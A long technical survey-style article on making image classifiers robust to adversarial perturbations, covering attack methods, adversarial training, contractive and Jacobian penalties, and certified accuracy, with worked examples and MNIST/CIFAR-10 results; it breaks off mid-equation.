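# Robustness built into neural networks by design and training: contractive penalties, Parseval networks and the link between random noise and adversarial perturbations

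## What it means for a classifier to be robust

In machine learning, a model is robust if its output stays correct when its input changes slightly. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, where failures are easy to show. An alteration no viewer would notice can make an accurate network mislabel a photograph. A small change chosen to make a model err is called an *adversarial perturbation*. One response is to train the network on altered images. Another is to design or train the network so that any small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. The classic ways of doing this are contractive penalties, which add a term to the training objective that penalizes sensitivity, and Parseval networks, which keep each layer's weights close to a matrix that never stretches a vector. Layers with an exact bound on their sensitivity were later developed from these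 methods.

### From pixels to scores

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is the usual test bed. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. It returns ten scores, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. (MNIST, an older and easier set of handwritten digits, has 784 grey values per image.)

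The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the top score. The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, so it is zero on the boundary and positive everywhere else. The margin is a gap between outputs, though, and robustness concerns a gap between inputs: how far does the image have to move before the label changes? Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at an input $x$ as the length of the shortest perturbation $r$ that changes the predicted label:

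$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that } \text{label}(x+r) \neq \text{label}(x).$$

The length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's label for $x$ is the distance to the nearest error, provided that the network classifies $x$ correctly and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains that any candidate for this perturbation can be checked geometrically, because the shortest one ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there.

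### Two ways to measure a change

Which change to an input is shortest depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value; Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe it as limiting how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change.

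The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of a change can differ a lot when the input has thousands of values. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, well above the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 moves each value by about 2.3 brightness steps, but an attacker could also put all of it on a single value and take it from half brightness to full, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. So neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

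Reported robustness differs between norms. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) tallied the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The average accuracy under attack was 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ list and 76.36% for the 20 on the ℓ2 list. The lists hold different models, so the comparison is loose, but a robustness figure means very little without the norm and size of the perturbations used to measure it.

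### The linear classifier, where everything has a formula

Consider a classifier with two classes and a single score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose sign gives the label. Here $f$ plays the part of one class's score minus the other's, so $|f(x)|$ is the margin. A perturbation $r$ changes the score by $w \cdot r$. For a given length of $r$, that change is largest when $r$ points along $w$, and it then equals the length of $r$ times the length of $w$. To bring the score to zero therefore takes a step of length

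$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \text{namely } r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the score is 20 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away from $x$. The perturbation $(-2.4, -3.2)$ moves $x$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is zero. In the ℓ∞ norm, the score is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7, so the distance is 20/7 ≈ 2.86. The attacker reaches the boundary by lowering both coordinates by that amount. With more than two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeat the calculation for each rival class, dividing the gap in scores by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, and take the smallest result.

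Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten raises the margin from 20 to 200 but does not move the boundary. A large margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if we also know how steeply the scores can change.

### How much a function can stretch its input

For a network with curved boundaries there is no such formula, and steepness varies from place to place. The *Jacobian* records it: the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, at one point. Take a toy function with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two outputs, $G(x_1, x_2) = (1.5x_1^2,\; 2x_1^2 + 2.5x_2^2)$. Its Jacobian, in general and at the corner $(1, 1)$, is

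$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3x_1 & 0 \\ 4x_1 & 5x_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(1,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A tiny step $r$ away from the corner changes the output by about $J r$, and the size of the change depends on the direction of the step. A matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and its *singular values* are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. For $J$ at the corner, they are √45 ≈ 6.71 for steps along $(1, 1)$ and √5 ≈ 2.24 for steps along $(1, -1)$.

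The *spectral norm* is the largest singular value, 6.71, and the matrix stretches no vector by more than that factor. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(9 + 16 + 25) ≈ 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Unlike the spectral norm, which measures only the largest stretch, the Frobenius norm reflects all directions together. Dividing it by √2 here gives 5, the root-mean-square stretch over all directions.

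The *Lipschitz constant* describes the whole function rather than its behavior at one point. It is the smallest number $L$ such that, for any two inputs, the outputs differ by at most $L$ times the difference between the inputs. For a smooth function on a convex region, it equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in that region. On the unit square, $G$ is steepest at $(1, 1)$, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 6.71 there. Its Jacobian is all zeros at $(0, 0)$, so someone who measured it only near the origin would conclude that $G$ barely responds to its input.

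Networks are chains of layers, and Lipschitz constants multiply along a chain. A layer that computes $Wx + b$ has a constant equal to the spectral norm of $W$. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, never increases the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the layer constants gives an upper bound for the whole network, often a very loose one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed the layer bounds for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. They ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the eight of them multiply to about 790,000, before one counts the normalisation layers. As they point out, a large bound does not show that adversarial perturbations exist, whereas a small one rules them out. (Strictly, it has to be small relative to the margin; the factor of ten above applies here too.)

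### How adversarial examples came to light

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and after them Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of emails. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, the weakness of linear classifiers was common knowledge by 2010, and the idea that nonlinear ones might be safer was becoming more popular.

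Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested that hope in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. They lowered a classifier's "malicious" score by following its gradient, within a maximum distance from the starting sample. Their main targets were detectors of malicious PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords to a file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files and gradient descent had no slope to follow. The attack worked much better when the researchers added a term that pulled the files towards legitimate ones. This is an early example of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although nearby errors still exist. *Wild Patterns* also credits this paper with the first adversarial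 examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers, but the digit experiment printed in the paper, which turns a 3 into a 7, used a linear one.

Szegedy and colleagues came to the problem independently while studying deep image networks, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range, and found one for every sample they tested on every network. On one small MNIST network, changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel made the network misclassify every test image, while random noise of about the same size left the error rate at 2.2%.

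### Two attacks and a training method

Later attacks mostly use the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker uses the same methods as training to raise the loss, but holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the input $x$, whose correct label is $y$.

The cheapest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only its signs, and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

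$$x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ limit, and it is the one used in the 20/7 calculation above. For a deep network it is an approximation, but often a good enough one. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, an otherwise accurate network misclassified 89.4% of the images Goodfellow and colleagues made this way.

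Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, it projects any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from a random point inside the allowed box and argue that it is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone, because repeated runs from many starting points ended at nearly the same loss. They present the claim as a conjecture and accept that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

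*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training loop. Each step perturbs the training inputs so as to maximise the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mixture of clean and one-step examples, the error on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger ε this kind of training fails: the network fits the one-step examples and shows no robustness at all to PGD. So they trained with PGD itself.

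Their CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. The same network got 56.1% right under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, so its accuracy fell only because the attacks got stronger.

### Average error, worst error found, worst error proved impossible

Results about robustness address three different questions that are easily confused. The first is how often the model errs, on average, when random noise disturbs the input. Sampling gives an estimate of this error rate, which describes typical disturbances but does not limit the effect of the worst one, as the MNIST figures of Szegedy and colleagues show.

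*Empirical robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried so far. A better attack can only lower it, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Similarly, the size of the perturbations an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would change the model's answer. DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. On one CIFAR-10 network, it needed perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's length, while the one-step attack needed 12%. Relying on the one-step attack would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness fivefold. *Revisiting DeepFool* shows that DeepFool's perturbations are often not perpendicular to the decision boundary, so shorter ones exist.

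The record of published defences is some reason to be suspicious of robustness claims. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) describes how researchers broke defensive distillation, once the leading defence, within a year, and broke several defences from a single 2018 conference shortly after their acceptance. Evaluation has since become more standardised. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. In Bunzel's tally, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

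*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any label change within a stated distance. It errs in the opposite direction, because a proof can fail where the prediction is in fact safe. For a fixed norm and size, then,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

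Computing the middle term exactly is infeasible for networks of practical size. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding it for ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the computing time can grow explosively with the size of the network. They also stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier has an exact proof for every input, but if its boundary runs close to the data, the proofs cover distances too small to be useful.

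### Encouraged or enforced

Methods that limit a network's sensitivity also differ in how strictly they enforce the limit. A *penalty* adds a multiple of the size of a Jacobian or a weight matrix to the loss, and training trades that term off against accuracy. A *constraint* enforces the limit regardless of its effect on accuracy. For instance, a network can divide a freely trained matrix by its spectral norm before applying it to the input. Dividing the 2 × 2 matrix above by its spectral norm, 6.71, makes its largest singular value exactly 1, and the same holds for any nonzero matrix that training produces, divided by its own norm. Brau and colleagues classify methods by this distinction, since a penalty pulls the weights towards the desired set but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

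The distinction is not quite absolute. After training with a penalty on the weight matrices, one can compute their spectral norms and derive a certificate from them, though it may be a poor one. A penalty on the Jacobian at the training points is weaker, because it yields no bound that holds anywhere else. For example, $G$ would pass a check of its Jacobian at the origin but still stretch its input by a factor of 6.71 at the corner.

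## Contractive penalties applied layer by layer

Penalising the Jacobian at the training points began as a way to learn better features, two years before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. Researchers then often trained a network in two stages, first without labels to find useful features and then with labels to classify. An *autoencoder* was a common tool for the first stage. Its encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into a list of hidden values $h = f(x)$, and its decoder $g$ tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, added the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the training objective:

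$$\sum_{x}\Big( L\big(x, g(f(x))\big) + \lambda\, \|J_f(x)\|_F^2 \Big),$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contractive penalty.

### Reconstruction against contraction

Neither term is much use alone. The penalty is smallest when the encoder returns the same $h$ for every image. With the reconstruction term alone, an autoencoder that has more hidden values than pixels can copy its input without learning any structure in it. With both terms, the encoder has to preserve the differences that distinguish the training images, but it can be insensitive to other changes. If handwritten digits vary in slant, for example, they cannot be reconstructed from an $h$ that doesn't depend on slant. Few digits differ by a scatter of grey specks, so ignoring specks increases the reconstruction error very little.

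The encoder could shrink every hidden value a hundredfold and the decoder could enlarge it again, which would cut the penalty by a factor of 10,000 without changing the reconstruction. Rifai and colleagues closed this loophole by making the decoder use the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix, so shrinking the encoder's weights also shrinks the decoder's.

On MNIST, a classifier that started from these features had a test error of 1.14%, compared with 1.78% for a plain autoencoder, and the average Jacobian norm was 24 times smaller. An autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise came close on both measures. The error rates are for ordinary test images, without adversarial perturbations.

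In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, a technical report on the same work, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) also measured contraction further from the data. They took an image, picked a random point at distance $r$ from it, and divided the distance between the two hidden representations by $r$. For the contractive autoencoder, this ratio rose with $r$ until $r$ reached about the largest distance between two training images, so the encoder contracts most strongly right around the data. This was intended, because equal contraction everywhere would only change the scale. It is less reassuring for robustness, since an adversarial perturbation moves the input away from the data. The measurement also averages over random directions, whereas an attacker would choose the worst one.

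### Cleaning the input first

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, extended the penalty to classifiers after first trying a simpler approach. They used four MNIST networks. Two were fully connected ReLU networks, N100-100-10 and N200-200-10, whose names give the sizes of the two hidden layers and the output. The third, AE400-10, was a classifier built on an autoencoder, and the fourth was a small convolutional network (ConvNet).

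Gu and Rigazio used a version of Szegedy and colleagues' attack that needed less computation. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss for a chosen wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the best weighting for each image, while Gu and Rigazio fixed one weighting per network and dataset, chosen to keep the perturbations small while more than 99% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate is therefore near 100% by design, and the networks can differ only in the size of the perturbation, or *distortion*.

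Gu and Rigazio print the distortion as $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2$, where $x'$ is the adversarial image and $n = 784$ is the number of pixels. The formula is almost certainly missing a square root. Szegedy and colleagues, whose procedure they follow, include the root and list Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 as a distortion of 0.1, where a mean square would be 0.01. The two papers also report distortions of the same order for similar networks. With the root, a distortion of 0.084 is a typical change of 21 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, or an ℓ2 length of 0.084 × √784 ≈ 2.35. Without it, the typical change would be 74 steps, which is hard to reconcile with perturbations that Gu and Rigazio call "often imperceptible".

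Adding noise or blur to the attacked images undid only part of the damage, so they trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial images back into the originals and leave clean images alone. Placed in front of the ConvNet, it cut the error on adversarial test images from 100% to 2.6%. An autoencoder trained on adversarial images for the smallest network also worked for the ConvNet, reducing the error on the ConvNet's own adversarial images to 7.7%. With a denoising autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise, errors ranged from 4.9% to 11.5% across the four networks.

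But all those adversarial images targeted the classifier alone. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, so an attacker can compute gradients through all of it. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the combination, the average distortion needed to fool the ConvNet was 0.038, down from 0.095 for the ConvNet alone. Across all four networks, it fell by between 41% and 60%. Those figures are for the autoencoders trained on adversarial images. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness in the Gaussian version but don't give distortions. They suspect that an autoencoder trained without reference to the classes adds new blind spots, and conclude that flatness has to be part of training the whole network.

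### From the ideal penalty to a sum over layers

Ideally, they write, one would penalise the Jacobian of the network's outputs $y$ with respect to its inputs $x$. With $t$ as the correct label, the objective is

$$\sum_{(x,t)} \Big( L(t, y) + \lambda \Big\| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} \Big\|_F^2 \Big).$$

The classification loss now does the job that reconstruction did in the autoencoder, by stopping the network from becoming constant. (Gu and Rigazio print the norms unsquared, although they describe the autoencoder's penalty as a squared norm. The square keeps the algebra simple.)

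They judged this penalty too expensive, because training has to compute the derivatives through every layer and then differentiate them again with respect to the weights. Their *Deep Contractive Network* penalises each layer separately. For a network with $H$ hidden layers, where $h_0 = x$ and $h_{H+1} = y$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{(x,t)} \Big( L(t, y) + \sum_{j=1}^{H+1} \lambda_j \Big\| \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}} \Big\|_F^2 \Big).$$

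Each term is cheap. Suppose a layer receives a vector $u$ and its $i$-th unit computes $h_i = s(z_i)$, where $z_i = w_i \cdot u + b_i$ and $s$ is the activation function. By the chain rule, the derivative of $h_i$ with respect to $u_k$ is $s'(z_i) W_{ik}$. Squaring these entries and adding them up gives

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i s'(z_i)^2\, \|w_i\|_2^2 .$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its derivative is $h_i(1-h_i)$. The penalty is then $\sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \|w_i\|_2^2$, which Rifai and colleagues found takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by pushing units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. With the weights fixed, moving a unit from 0.5 to 0.95 divides its term in the penalty by about 28. Rifai and colleagues saw units move towards these extremes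 on MNIST, where 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% for the plain autoencoder.

A unit can be flat at a training point and still be fragile nearby. Take a unit with a single input and its threshold at 0.5, so that $h = s(w(u - 0.5))$, and a training point at $u = 0.6$. With $w = 1$ the derivative there is 0.249. With $w = 100$ it is 0.0045, and the penalty is about 3,000 times smaller. Yet the unit with $w = 100$ is far more fragile, because lowering $u$ by 0.1 takes its output from almost 1 to 0.5, where its slope is 25. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, discourages such large weights, and Gu and Rigazio applied it everywhere except in the convolutional layers.

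For ReLU, the derivative is 1 when $z_i$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the penalty reduces to

$$\sum_{i \,:\, z_i > 0} \|w_i\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty's gradient with respect to $w_i$ is $2w_i$ for an active unit, the same as for weight decay, and zero for an inactive one. Over the whole training set, a unit that is active on 30% of the images therefore gets 30% of the full decay. Because a tiny change in the weights leaves a ReLU unit's derivative at 0 or 1, gradient descent can't lower the penalty by gradually moving the unit into a flatter region and can only shrink its weights. An inactive unit adds nothing to the penalty, however large its weights, even if a slight change to the image would switch it on.

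In a linear classifier, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so the contractive penalty is weight decay. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured its effect on linear classifiers trained on MNIST. As they raised the decay strength from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 1, the distortion needed to cause misclassification grew from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, while the test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

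### What the sum controls and what it misses

Like Lipschitz constants, the norms of the layer Jacobians multiply to an upper bound for the whole network, so if every layer term is small enough, the whole Jacobian is small too. The converse fails. Take two linear layers:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

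Together, the two layers return the input unchanged, but each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of their norms is 100. The ideal penalty for this network is 2, the squared Frobenius norm of the identity matrix, while the layer-wise sum is 100.01 + 100.01 = 200.02. The first layer stretches one coordinate tenfold and the second shrinks it back, but each term in the sum depends on only one matrix, so the sum does not account for this cancellation.

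Training could repair this particular case. Two identity matrices compute the same function with a sum of only 4, and the trick survives a ReLU between the layers, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing. How far can such rebalancing go? Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, start from a known identity for matrices:

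$$\min_{UV^\top = A} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2\big) = \|A\|_* ,$$

where $\|A\|_*$ is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. For the identity matrix above, both sides equal 2. They then prove a version for smooth nonlinear functions made of two parts. Minimising the loss plus half the sum of the two squared Jacobian norms, averaged over the data, reaches the same optimum as minimising the loss plus the nuclear norm of the whole Jacobian.

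At its best, then, a two-part sum penalises the whole Jacobian through its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, whereas Gu and Rigazio's ideal penalty adds up their squares. The ideal penalty is 2 both for a Jacobian with singular values 1 and 1 and for one with √2 and 0. The nuclear norm is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so the layer-wise sum favours the second, which responds to fewer directions but has the larger worst-case stretch. That could well be the wrong choice against an attacker who picks the direction. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best split among all smooth functions, with as many hidden values as it likes. Gu and Rigazio's networks had fixed widths, and those with two or more hidden layers had at least three terms in the sum.

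A preference for few directions can be harmless if they are the right ones. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues study classifiers that minimise the loss under a limit on the size of the whole Jacobian and the offset at each training point. When the training data are sparse enough for the network to fit each point independently, every row of the optimal Jacobian is a multiple of the training image itself. Near that image, the scores respond only to scaling it up or down. The researchers prove that this gives the greatest robustness among comparable linear models, but their measure replaces the network with its linear approximation at the training point.

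Depth is a further problem because the penalty adds the layers' squared Frobenius norms, while the limits on how much each layer can stretch a vector multiply. Two layers with a Frobenius norm of 2 add a total of 8 to the penalty and together can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 4. Ten such layers add 40, and the maximum factor rises to 1,024.

Gu and Rigazio concede that the layer-wise objective does not guarantee a solution to the ideal one and that it limits the network's capacity. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced defensive distillation, makes the same criticism about capacity. Gu and Rigazio did not measure how much accuracy the layer-wise version loses compared with the ideal one, but they called for a study of it.

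### The MNIST results

The contractive penalty raised the average distortion for all four networks. The table compares the penalty with the earlier attempt, in which an autoencoder cleaned the input.

| Network | Distortion: plain | with autoencoder in front | with contractive penalty | Clean test error: plain | with autoencoder in front | with contractive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
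| N200-200-10 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| AE400-10 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| ConvNet | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The smallest network gained the most, with the ℓ2 length of the average perturbation rising 27%, from about 2.35 to 3.0. The others gained 17%, 8% and 12%. Gu and Rigazio describe the loss of accuracy as insignificant. Half a percentage point is small, but on networks this accurate it means roughly a quarter to a third more mistakes for every network except AE400-10, whose error did not change.

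The more telling comparison is with Gaussian noise, because adding a little noise to the training images acts much like a Jacobian penalty and needs no new objective. Gu and Rigazio ran it on N200-200-10, with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Training of N200-200-10 | Distortion | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.087 | 1.6% |
| Noise on the input | 0.095 | 1.8% |
| Noise on the input and all hidden layers | 0.099 | 2.0% |
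| Contractive penalty | 0.102 | 2.0% |
| Contractive penalty and noise on the input | 0.108 | 2.2% |

Noise on every layer gave four-fifths of the penalty's gain at the same test error. The remaining difference, 0.102 against 0.099, is weak evidence that the penalty is better, because the results include no measure of variation between training runs. Gu and Rigazio argued for the penalty on the practical ground that noise needs many passes through the data to work. Using both methods together gave a gain of 0.021, close to 0.023, the sum of their separate gains.

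### One attack on one dataset

These results all come from one small dataset and one attack, which still succeeded on every image. That alone does not count against the penalty, because Gu and Rigazio tuned the attack to succeed. But they report only average distortions, not accuracy at a fixed perturbation size, so we can't tell whether most images became somewhat harder to attack or a few became much harder.

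The attack may also have missed errors closer to the original images. A penalty that flattens the network around the data could hamper the optimiser without moving the decision boundary, particularly if the network has saturated units. The attack tries to keep perturbations small, so it is less crude than a single gradient step, but its results depend on the set-up. Szegedy and colleagues, who ran a separate search for each image, reported a perturbation size of 0.058 for their 100-100-10 network with sigmoid units. The figure for Gu and Rigazio's plain 100-100-10 network was 0.084. That difference is larger than any improvement the contractive penalty produced.

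Balestriero and Baraniuk (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, object that penalties of this type guarantee nothing away from the training points, and instead use the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. This bound can be very loose, as in the example of the diagonal matrices.

A re-test under stronger attacks would settle some of this, but the surveys don't cite one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says that the Deep Contractive Network was reasonably robust to the original attack and that many stronger attacks have appeared since. Wiyatno and colleagues, in their catalogue of defences, name the attack that defeated each of many later proposals. They name none for the Deep Contractive Network, probably more because researchers neglected it than because it is strong. They say that adversarial training with PGD achieves the same goal "but better",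 because it makes a network rely on fewer, more reliable features, but they cite no experiment that compares the two directly.

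## Penalties on the gradient of the whole network

Gu and Rigazio rejected a penalty on the whole network because it required too much computation, but later work found practical versions. Researchers have penalised three quantities: the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the Jacobian of the scores, and the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the image changes.

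A short calculation connects them. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities $p$ with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the scores and $y$ a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss and its matrix of second derivatives $H$ are then

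$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top (p - y), \qquad H \approx J^\top \big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J .$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, then $p - y$ and the matrix in the middle of $H$ are both close to zero. The loss can therefore be almost flat at an image where the scores are very steep.

### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun penalised the loss gradient in the early 1990s, because they expected a less sensitive network to make fewer mistakes on new data. Their method is called *double backpropagation*. Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards from the loss through the layers. One pass gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, and a second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived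 the idea as a defence, under the name input-gradient regularisation:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big( \ell(x,y) + \lambda \,\|\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\|_2^2 \Big).$$

The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and two similar datasets, one of them SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. The penalised networks resisted adversarial images made for other networks much better than ordinary networks. However, they seemed vulnerable to adversarial images made for them, and those images also fooled all the other networks. The penalty slightly more than doubled training time, while one-step adversarial training roughly tripled it.

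The accuracy figures cover only single-step attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez thought accuracy was misleading for stronger attacks, because the altered images often resembled the attack's target class. In a pilot study, 11 people judged such images. On MNIST, they chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made against a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. If an attack turns one digit into another, the network's label should change too. The study was too small to show how often this happens, and it doesn't replace measuring accuracy under a strong attack with a fixed size limit.

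### The Jacobian of the scores

A penalty on $J$ itself ignores the labels and the network's confidence. Computing its Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, which means 1,000 passes for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it with a single pass. They draw a random vector $v$ of length 1, with one entry per class, and compute the gradient of $v \cdot z$ with respect to the pixels, where $z$ is the vector of scores. That gradient is $v^\top J$. With $C$ classes,

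$$\|J\|_F^2 = C \;\mathbb{E}_v \,\|v^\top J\|_2^2 .$$

For the toy matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$, the vector $v = (1, 0)$ gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and $v = (0, 1)$ gives 2 × 41 = 82. Their average is 50, the squared Frobenius norm. A single draw can give anything from 10 to 90, but the errors partly cancel over a batch of images. With batches of 100 images, training with one draw per image produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact penalty. (One formula in the paper leaves out the factor $C$, but the algorithm includes it.) Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) had already used the same estimator in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, aiming to improve ordinary accuracy.

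On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1, with a test accuracy of 99.0% compared with 98.9% without regularisation. Weight decay alone reduced the norm to 4.6. The penalised network also did better under PGD than an adversarially trained one, but the comparison was uneven because Hoffman and colleagues trained the latter on one-step attacks of at most 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, and then tested both networks with changes of up to 32 levels.

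Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, reached a similar conclusion on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The penalty generally did better than adversarial training, and the two together did better still. They tested against DeepFool, the one-step attack and an attack that changes only a few pixels, so their results don't show how well the penalty works against PGD. Hoffman and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, say that Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise substitute improves robustness only marginally.

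### Why a gradient penalty resembles adversarial training

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell$. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the one-step attack maximises this, and each pixel contributes ε times the absolute value of its derivative. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation points along the gradient. In general,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_* ,$$

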